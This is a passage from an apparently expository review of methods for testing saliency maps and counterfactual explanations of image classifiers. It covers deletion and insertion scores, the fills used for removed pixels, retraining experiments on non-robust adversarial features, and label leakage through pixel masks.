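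*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) lets the image change only within a region chosen beforehand. This makes the result easier to interpret, because the reader knows which parts of the image stayed fixed. A successful edit shows that changing the region is enough to change the classification. A failed edit shows less, because the classifier may still use the region. For example, no edit to the beak would stop the bird classifier from predicting the class while the wing remained visible, although the classifier responds to both.

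The usual reply to these objections is that an unconstrained search is not neutral either, because it leaves the range of images on which the classifier was trained. For example, classifiers can label greyed-out pictures as jigsaw puzzles. Similarly, when *CounterFlow* was trained without the part that ties edits to real images, the FID rose above 400, and only 48.9 per cent of the images reached the target class. Elliott and colleagues expected a well-trained classifier to behave smoothly if a search could be kept among natural images.

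The reply is right about unconstrained searches, but it does not justify relying on a generator. Bender and colleagues found reason to expect erratic scores among realistic images too, and a generator can keep the search among realistic images only to the extent that it has learned to produce them. A generator trained on skin photographs without rulers cannot add a ruler. It could therefore produce thousands of realistic counterfactuals for the cancer classifier that relied on rulers, and none would contain one.

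## Scores based on deleting and restoring pixels

A saliency map can score well on localisation error by marking the object, even if the classifier relies on the surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed in 2018 to evaluate saliency maps by the classifier's responses.

The deletion score starts with the whole image and removes pixels in order of importance, the most important first. The insertion score starts with a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Each is the area under the curve of the class score:

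$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_{\setminus q})\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f_c(x_q)\,dq$$

Here $x_{\setminus q}$ is the image without the most important fraction $q$ of its pixels, and $x_q$ is the image with only that fraction restored. With a good map, the class score should fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, which gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

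For the bird classifier, which needs either the beak or the wing, suppose that a map ranks the segments as beak, wing, branch, sky. The class score is 0.9 at the start, 0.9 without the beak, and 0.1 from then on. Averaging the scores at the two ends of each step gives

$$\text{Deletion} = 0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4$$

| Order of importance | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
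|---|---|---|
| Beak, wing, branch, sky | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Beak, branch, wing, sky | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sky, branch, wing, beak | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The second order wrongly ranks the branch above the wing. The insertion score does not reflect this mistake, because the beak alone restores the class score. If the classifier needed both the beak and the wing, the deletion score would fail to reflect it instead.

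Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so multiplying all the importances by ten changes nothing. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the numbers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula as

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\Phi^\top I - [f_c(x) - f_c(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

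where $I$ is a random change subtracted from the image and $\Phi$ is the list of importances. The importances predict how far the score will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction.

Infidelity depends on the choice of $I$. If $I$ hides one random segment of the bird picture, sliding occlusion's four zeros predict every response correctly, so their infidelity is 0, while LIME's values of 0.4 for the beak and the wing have an infidelity of 0.08. If $I$ hides the beak and the wing together, LIME correctly predicts a fall of 0.8, so its infidelity is 0, while the zeros have an infidelity of 0.64.

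### Scoring a search by its own objective

In 2019, Wagner and colleagues used the deletion score to compare their optimised mask with other methods on ImageNet's validation images. For ResNet50, the mask scored 0.064, RISE 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding grey square 0.142. The order was the same for VGG16. They took the other methods' scores from Petsiuk and colleagues instead of running those methods themselves, so differences in procedure may account for some of the gap.

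They attribute the mask's lead to its fine detail, which is probably part of the reason. But their search also optimised the mask for nearly what the deletion score measures. The search turned as few pixels grey as possible, trying up to four settings of the size penalty and stopping once the class score fell below 2 per cent of its original value. The deletion score measures how fast the class score falls as those same pixels are turned grey. RISE has a milder version of this advantage, since it also dims pixels to a constant value and records the response, whereas Grad-CAM doesn't use greyed images.

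For the linear cat classifier, the map with the best deletion score is a fine speckle. Suppose that plain grey scores zero and that each of the 3,072 colour values in the photograph adds or subtracts 0.0125. If the photograph scores 4, then 1,696 values raise the score and 1,376 lower it. A search can pick out only values that raise the score, and turning 320 of them grey, about a tenth of the picture, brings the score to zero. If a map instead marks whole regions in which the two kinds of value are evenly mixed, the score reaches zero only when the entire picture is grey.

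The speckle explains the linear classifier correctly. In a deep network, a similar speckle could equally be an artefact that works only on half-grey pictures, and its deletion score would be just as good. A fairer test of an optimised mask would remove its pixels in a way that the search did not use.

### Damage or lost evidence

A photograph with a third of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. If its class score falls, the missing pixels may have contained evidence the classifier relies on, or the classifier may handle damaged images poorly. This out-of-distribution objection applies to deletion, insertion and infidelity.

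Petsiuk and colleagues were aware of the problem. They used blur for insertion to avoid false objects like the balloon, and this also raised every method's insertion score. For deletion they used a constant colour, because blurring small patches removes too little. They wrote that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". An attacker has the same aim, and it is a strange reason to choose a fill if the purpose is to find out what the classifier uses on undamaged photographs.

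Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how much of the fall in accuracy comes from damage to the image. They blurred pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Let $F$ be the total accuracy lost along the curve when the most important pixels are blurred first, and $U$ the total when the least important are blurred first. Blurring unimportant pixels damages the image but removes little useful information, so $U$ gives an upper limit on the effect of damage.

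The important pixels might form shapes that do more damage, however. To allow for this, Brocki and Chung applied each mask to a different photograph, shifted by a random 10 to 100 pixels. There the mask says nothing about importance, so both orders should remove equally useful information. Any remaining difference between the losses, $F_s - U_s$, must come from the shapes. The part of $F$ that comes from lost information then lies between $F - \delta$ and $F$, where

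$$\delta = U + \max(F_s - U_s,\; 0)$$

For $U$, they used the method with the smallest loss, which makes the limit tighter. With up to 20 per cent of the pixels blurred, they found:

| Method | Accuracy loss $F$ | Most that damage could explain, $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Plain gradient | 0.038 | 0.004 |
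| Random order | 0.021 | 0.008 |

The ranges do not overlap, so on these figures damage cannot explain the ranking. With up to 40 per cent blurred, the two versions of SmoothGrad were no longer distinguishable, but both still ranked above the rest.

This is a useful answer to the objection, but it depends on an assumption that fails for adversarial search. Brocki and Chung assume that a mask does about as much damage on one photograph as on another, unlike an adversarial pattern, which an optimiser fits to a single image. If a search found a mask that fools the network on one photograph, the mask would probably lose its effect on the next, and the calculation would count the artefact as lost information. The four methods they tested compute gradients and do not search for a mask. Even for those methods, a hole in the main object may disrupt a network's output more than the same hole in the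 background, which would make $\delta$ too small.

Another response to the objection is to retrain the classifier on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this tests the retrained classifier instead of the original.

### Changing how the pixels disappear

If a deletion score measured what a classifier uses, it should not depend much on how one removes the pixels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches from 116 test scans in four ways. Three replaced the patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using a patch in its computation, which requires access to the inside of the network.

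| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights that control how the transformer's patches exchange information. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the deleted pixels. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, at least for the top-ranked methods. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout change places, but their scores differ by 0.01 at most, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap every time.

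Black patches had a much clearer effect, with every method they tested scoring about the same as a random order. The scores were around 0.35, and a classifier that gave all altered scans the same output would average a third over the three classes. This suggests that the first few black patches wiped out most of the differences between scans. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, since their black lay far outside the normal range of intensities. But their white was equally extreme, and the best methods scored better than chance with it, so a fill's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how much it spoils the test.

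They also found that some of Grad-CAM's lead came from computing its maps for a specific class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Two attention maps that don't depend on the class scored 0.407 and 0.413.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) found a larger reversal. They trained four kinds of network to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Each image maps which chips on a wafer pass or fail. They explained ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, with Attention Rollout, which follows the attention weights through all layers. They explained the other three networks with Grad-CAM. One of these, Swin-Tiny, is also a transformer, but it keeps a spatial map of the image as convolutional networks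 do.

| Network and method | Zero fill | Blur fill | RISE, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

These deletion scores come from one training run per network and 198 wafers. The two transformers came first and second with zero fill, which sets pixels to the background value, but last with blur. Jia and colleagues think that blur leaves traces of a compact defect that the network can still recognise, and that this puts a sharply focused map at a disadvantage.

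In the first two columns, both the network and the explanation method vary, so the scores cannot show that one kind of network is easier to explain. The RISE column uses one method for all four networks, and most of the gap disappears. This suggests that the gap under zero fill came mainly from the explanation methods. RISE lost its lead on photographs of industrial products, where it scored 0.886 for the ResNet18 network and Grad-CAM scored a better 0.413.

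Deletion works badly for one class of wafer, those without a defect pattern, whatever the method. For this class, the average scores over three training runs ranged from 0.593 to 0.873. A likely reason is that the label depends on the absence of a pattern, so there is no pattern to delete.

### Why the criteria disagree

Different fills might disagree because some are bad at removing evidence, but Shanklin and colleagues show that criteria can disagree even without this error. In their example, a classifier with four features has a score of 20 when all are present, and removing a feature never raises the score. Three explanations give the features different importances. The explanations are judged by infidelity and by two criteria that depend only on each explanation's top two features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when those two are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only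 those two remain.

| Importances of the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The first gives exactly the fall in the model's score when each feature is removed alone, which is the only kind of change this version of infidelity tests. The second identifies the pair of features that preserves the most score when only that pair is kept, and the third identifies the pair whose removal lowers the score most. All nine numbers are correct, so more careful measurement would not make the measures agree on which explanation is best.

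Shanklin and colleagues examined eight such criteria and concluded that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A heatmap does not show whether its bright pixels are necessary, sufficient or proportional to some change in the score, so people have to choose a criterion that fits how they will use the explanation. This argument is convincing for criteria that measure different things, but its implications are less clear when two ways of filling in deleted pixels give different results under the same criterion. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the two fills test different questions or the difference is a measurement error.

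The disagreement has practical consequences when people train a classifier to produce better-looking explanations. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained a second version with a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that don't move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. They tested both versions in five rounds on patients left out of training.

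| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal by region (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but only insertion improved, while deletion got worse and removal by region stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between rounds, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed. The better localisation is therefore no evidence that the explanations became more faithful, though the result does not show that the penalty made them less faithful either.

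One reason for caution with these scans is that earlier work showed a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the image outside the tumour. If the network does this, a faithful map should mark those parts. The penalty also changes the network, so the table compares two classifiers as well as two sets of heatmaps, and one classifier may be more confident on damaged scans. For meningioma, one of the three tumour types, the ordinary network had an insertion score of 0.96 and a deletion score of 0.69, both far above its averages. Both scores would be high if the network tended to classify damaged scans as meningioma.

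A good deletion score therefore supports a response claim about a series of altered images. For the optimised mask, the claim is that ResNet50's class score falls quickly when these pixels turn grey in this order. Inferring the use claim from this requires a further argument that turning pixels grey has the same effect as the feature being absent from an ordinary photograph, and nobody has such an argument for most photographs.

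Wafers are a promising exception, because people know what a wafer looks like without the defect. Zero fill replaces failing chips with background, which leaves holes that a real wafer would not normally have. Replacing the failing chips with passing ones would produce a realistic wafer, so the classifier's response would be much better evidence of which features it uses. Jia and colleagues did not try this.

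## Experiments that retrain on the exposed features

Deletion scores measure how one classifier responds to damaged images. Researchers can also test the data claim directly by training a new classifier on only the patterns that a search exposed. If it then classifies new images clearly better than chance, the patterns must carry information about the label, provided that the training images contained no other information about the label, which is difficult to ensure.

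### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested adversarial noise in this way. They began by defining non-robust features mathematically. Take two classes with the labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature be a function $f$ that gives each image a number, with an average of zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

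$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, if the average agreement is 0.1 and a tiny change to the image can shift $f$ by 0.3, the worst-case agreement is −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class.

Ordinary training does not penalise a model for using such features. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the measurements for each class follow a normal distribution. In an invented example of this kind, one measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A second, independent measurement averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either one alone classifies 84 per cent of animals correctly. The best combination gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first and classifies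 92 per cent correctly. But if an attacker shifts the second measurement by only 0.2 towards the wrong class, accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, here a ResNet-50, on the training images.
2. Choose a wrong class for every training image, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "deer" for every cat.
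3. Alter the image very slightly until the classifier gives it the wrong class.
4. Label the altered image with that wrong class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels only.
6. Test the new classifier on untouched test images with their true labels.

On CIFAR-10, the change could be at most a Euclidean distance of 0.5, or about two brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value if spread evenly. Restricted ImageNet, the other dataset, groups ImageNet pictures into a few broad classes.

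| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more convincing result. In its training set, the pictures that look like cats to a person are labelled "deer". A classifier that learned only from what people can see would therefore call every test cat a deer and get almost nothing right. The new classifier was right 43.7 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The faint changes towards "deer" must therefore resemble something in ordinary photographs of deer.

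Ilyas and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on these relabelled images. The kinds that learned most from the images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This suggests that adversarial examples carry over from one network to another because both have learned the same non-robust features.

In a companion experiment, researchers tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They altered a randomly chosen image until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image, then gave it that training image's label. A new classifier trained on such images in the ordinary way was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When the activations came from an ordinary network instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

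Ilyas and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers use non-robust features. This is plausible, since the ResNet-50 responds to these patterns when an attacker adds them, and ordinary photographs contain them too. But the accuracies in the table measure the new classifiers, which had little else to learn from. The original ResNet-50 could also learn from ears and antlers, and it might classify most photographs of deer correctly without the faint patterns.

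### Replies and later tests

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several replies, which the original team answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the version with random labels. Suppose a clearly visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random labels, its average agreement with the assigned label is 0 before the adversarial change. If the change shifts the feature by 0.1 towards that label, the agreement rises to 0.1, and a new classifier can learn from it. Under the fixed rule, the same shift raises the agreement only from −1 to −0.9, so the visible feature still points to the class opposite the assigned label.

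Goh measured this leakage with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A new linear classifier, trained on the randomly labelled images using only these features, got 23.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images right. Visible features could therefore account for part of the 63.3 per cent in the table, and perhaps for more than a linear classifier can detect. With the fixed rule, the new classifier got only 6.8 per cent right, which is below chance, so Goh found no leakage there.

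Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it classified 63.1 per cent of test images correctly. He used it to label the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, and trained a new ResNet-18 on those images with their incorrect labels. The new network still reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test images. In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels classified digits with 91.0 per cent accuracy.

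Wallace argues that wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this information consists of features that predict the label. For example, a half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog, and a new network can learn from this mistake that green goes with frogs, which is true in the dataset. Wallace shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial noise. But under the fixed rule, the labels do not depend on a network's mistakes. Without the noise, a network trained on those images would learn only to call cats deer, so the noise must have carried the useful information.

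The reply that matters most here is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). It describes adversarial noise that fools one network but contains nothing another network can learn from. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 $f$ on CIFAR-10, along with ten more ResNet18s $f_i$ from different starting weights. For an image of class $y$ and a wrong class $t$, his search minimises

$$\text{loss}\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{loss}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

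The noise has to give $f$ the wrong answer while the other ten networks keep the right one. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment under the fixed rule, with changes of up to 8/255 for each colour value:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After retraining: answers with the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
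| After retraining: answers by the wrong-label rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost nothing except to match the visible features to the wrong labels. The noise was therefore an artefact of the search, even though it was as faint as ordinary adversarial noise and fooled the original network almost as often. Someone who looked only at the original network's scores could not tell a non-robust feature from an artefact.

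Nakkiran also built a dataset that should contain no non-robust features. Its images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds of image even if an attacker changes every pixel by up to 0.9. But after a ResNet18 memorised 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, since a network that stopped training early did not have it.

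Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran agrees that ordinary attacks find some useful features, though the extent depends on the attack. In his table, the network trained on ordinary adversarial images followed the visible features more often than the noise. When he limited the Euclidean size of the change instead, the network followed the noise slightly more often (33.2 per cent against 27.3 per cent).

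Later work has mostly refined this picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extends the account of Ilyas and colleagues and describes robust and non-robust features as entangled. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the retraining experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and found the same general results. They also report that the images meant to contain only robust features still contain non-robust ones. Under attacks of up to 8/255, a network trained on those images was 2.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

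Crawford and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart without retraining on them. They train four more networks in the same way as the attacked one and average their outputs, written $\tilde f$. For an image $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$, they compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and $\rho$ is its average for pairs of ordinary images from the two classes involved. A value near 0 means the change hardly affects the other networks, which suggests a bug. A value of 1 means the change affects them as much as swapping the image for an ordinary one of the other class. On a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, very weak attacks often produced bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features of the data.

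Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to adversarial images with perturbations of up to 16/255. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong class 95.1 per cent of the time. Those the team made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent returned to the class of the original photograph. This is a good reason to jitter an image during a search, as Fong and Vedaldi did, because jitter should remove many artefacts and leave most non-robust features. But the network had been trained with the same random changes, so the test may work less well on networks that were not.

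The measure $JS_\Delta$ assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the same features. If the attacked network alone had learned a pattern that predicts the label, the measure would wrongly count it as a bug.

### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues seem to have found many such patterns in their 2020 study of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The study concerns what they call overinterpretation, in which a classifier confidently assigns a class based on parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They used backward selection to keep the 5 per cent of each image's pixels that mattered most for the predicted class, about 51 out of 1,024, and set the rest to the average colour. They then trained new networks on the reduced training images and tested them on the reduced test images.

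| Network | Whole images | Same network, reduced images | New network trained on reduced images | New network trained on random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people who classified 100 of these reduced images got 19.2 per cent right on average. They got 40.0 per cent right with 30 per cent of the pixels, and 68.2 per cent with 50 per cent. They had not practised on reduced images, but the original networks had not been trained on them either and lost almost no accuracy. The human test used slightly different versions of the three networks, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

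Adversarial training did not prevent overinterpretation. Carter and colleagues also found tiny sufficient subsets of pixels for an adversarially trained network and for an ImageNet vision transformer. Averaging several networks reduced overinterpretation somewhat, because the average needed more pixels to stay confident than any single network.

Carter and colleagues trained a new ResNet20 and a new VGG16 on the pixels that one ResNet18 had selected, and both reached 94.9 per cent accuracy. These results seem to contradict the earlier finding that other, already trained networks got only 25.8 to 29.2 per cent right on the same pixels.

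Both results can be true if the networks learned different patterns. The reduced images may preserve a pattern that the other networks never learned because they could classify whole photographs without it. A network trained only on the reduced images could still learn that pattern. Carter and colleagues explain the result this way, and they conclude that the training data do little to determine which rule a network learns.

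The full set of results suggests that something else is going on as well:

| Network that selected the pixels | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

ResNet20 gets 92.5 per cent right when it trains on whole photographs, but 94.9 per cent when it trains on only the 5 per cent of each photograph's pixels that ResNet18 selected. A retrained network's accuracy depends on which network selected the pixels, and hardly at all on its own design. Every design can learn from every selection, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the patterns are not specific to one network. But the accuracies would be the same if the retrained networks had learned to infer the selecting network's answer from which pixels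 it chose.

### When a mask gives away the class

The choice of which pixels to keep can itself reveal the class. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a classifier sees whole photographs of cats and dogs and labels 95 per cent of them correctly. It then paints each photograph grey except for one pixel, in the top left corner if it chose cat and the bottom right if it chose dog. Although the pixel itself contains no information about the class, a new network trained on these images would also be right about 95 per cent of the time, because the pixel's position reveals the first classifier's answer.

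Backward selection could accidentally encode the class in its choice of which pixels to keep, although it isn't designed to. There are about $10^{87}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the choice can encode 288 bits. Identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits.

The colours of the selected pixels can also reveal the answer, as the linear cat classifier shows. Suppose that each of its 3,072 colour values adds or subtracts 0.0125, and that 1,537 of them count for "cat" and 1,535 against. The photograph scores 0.025, so the classifier barely answers "cat". A search that keeps 5 per cent of the values, all in favour of that answer, leaves an image that scores 1.9. If 1,535 values count for "cat" and 1,537 against, the photograph scores −0.025 and the reduced version −1.9. The search has made two photographs with nearly equal scores easy to separate, even though it left the remaining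 values unchanged.

Carter and colleagues based the selection on the predicted class instead of the true one, to avoid adding information about the true class of misclassified images. This was sensible, but the reduced image can still reveal the prediction, which is right more than nine times out of ten. ResNet20 was on average 3.5 percentage points more confident on the reduced images than on the whole ones.

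A simple control would be to train a network on the masks alone, with the selected pixels white and the rest black. If the network did well, the shapes of the masks must contain information about the class. This control would not detect any leakage through the colours of the selected pixels. Carter and colleagues report no such control, so it is unknown how much of the 92.5 per cent comes from patterns that were in the photographs before the selection.

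Leakage of this kind cannot explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues under the fixed rule, because they tested their new classifiers on untouched photographs. In Carter and colleagues' test images, the original network had selected which pixels to keep. When they tested the retrained networks on whole images instead, accuracy fell to 21.0 per cent for ResNet20, 20.9 for ResNet18 and 41.6 for VGG16. The ResNet20 trained on random pixels did better than the other ResNet20, at 38.7 per cent. Carter and colleagues point out that whole images are very unfamiliar to a network trained on scattered pixels, so these low figures don't prove leakage.

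Random pixels make a useful comparison because their positions cannot reveal the class. In the same study, a new Inception v3 trained on a random 10 per cent of each ImageNet photograph's pixels got 64.5 per cent of the test images right, compared with 71.4 per cent for one trained on the 10 per cent that the original network had selected. Almost any tenth of the pixels was therefore enough for most of the accuracy. When the network could give five answers instead of one, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4 per cent against 83.7. This fits the idea that the selection favours the original network's first answer at the expense of other information about the picture.

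The original Inception v3, trained on whole photographs, got only 0.75 per cent right on the random pixels. A new network could learn to predict the label from these pixels, so they contained a lot of information about it, but the original could use almost none of that information in this form. A retrained network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what the original network does.

The same problem affects ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test for saliency maps that Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ROAR removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from all training and test images, trains a new classifier on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. If the map is good, accuracy should fall a lot. Retraining answers the main objection to deletion scores, which is that accuracy may fall only because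 the altered images are unfamiliar to the classifier. In tests with ResNet-50, removing the pixels ranked highest by several common gradient-based maps lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random.

However, a correct map of the bird classifier from earlier, which needs either the beak or the wing, could fail this test. If the map marks the beak, ROAR removes the beak from every picture, and the new classifier can learn to recognise birds by their wings. Accuracy hardly falls, so the map looks wrong, although the original classifier does respond to beaks. ROAR measures whether the remaining pixels contain enough information to replace what it removed, which is a property of the data.

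The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If the map always marks the beak, ROAR leaves a beak-shaped patch of grey in every picture of a bird, and a new classifier can learn that this patch means "bird". Rong and colleagues made this objection in 2022 and proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours to make the region's outline hard to detect. ROAD also queries the original classifier instead of retraining, so it tests the classifier being explained, but again on altered images.

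Jethani and colleagues described a more general form of label leakage in 2023. An explanation for one chosen class can select the content that favours that class and leave out evidence against it. The selected part then predicts the class more strongly than the whole image does, as in the linear example, so the explanation looks good in any test that rewards a high score for the chosen class.

### Predictive patterns that may be artefacts

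Even without leakage, a pattern that predicts the label need not be a property of the objects photographed. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate about non-robust features has relied too much on dividing features into signal and noise. Retraining shows that some of these features are not noise, but they could still be artefacts of how the data was recorded or analysed.

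Buckner uses "artefact" here for something that can be an excellent predictor, unlike Nakkiran's noise, which is an artefact of the search and carries no information about ordinary images. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light source is and how strong it is, but its shape and colours depend largely on the lens. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, it overshoots near the jump. The overshoot marks the position of the jump very well, but its height is not the height of the signal.

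Whether such a pattern counts as an artefact depends on what someone wants to know. Rulers in the skin photographs help predict which images show cancer, as long as dermatologists keep putting rulers next to suspicious spots, but they are useless for finding a cancer that no dermatologist has noticed yet.

Buckner is equally wary of dismissing a pattern because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts may matter to other birds. A classifier's non-robust features could be like these contrasts or like the lens flare, and high accuracy after retraining is compatible with both.

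He suggests checking whether the same pattern appears under several different methods, which sociologists call triangulation. Nakkiran's ten extra networks and Crawford and colleagues' four provide a similar check. The pixels that Carter and colleagues selected do rather badly by this standard, because their positions varied with both the search and the network. For ResNet20, the selected pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image when the search broke ties in a fixed order, but moved towards the centre when it broke ties at random.

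Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-guided version of backward selection on ImageNet's larger photographs. It selected mostly pixels near the borders, such as the plate and table around a pizza, and they conclude that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. But the faster version also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10, where the original search had chosen other pixels for the same kind of network, so the preference for borders may come from the search method rather than the classifier. Carter and colleagues correctly reply that both selections are sufficient for the classifier. This shows that the classifier responds to each selection, but not which pixels it depends on when it has the whole photograph.

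Buckner's other test is to intervene on a feature and see what changes. A particular forest on a sunny day reliably gave him a visual migraine, so the migraine predicted the forest perfectly, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees. Similarly, adding a ruler to a photograph doesn't give the patient cancer, so the ruler isn't part of the disease. But if adding it changes the cancer classifier's answer, the classifier does respond to rulers. Retraining can establish that rulers predict the label. To show that the original classifier uses them, someone has to change the rulers in otherwise ordinary photographs and check whether its answers change.

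## Planted features and tests with people

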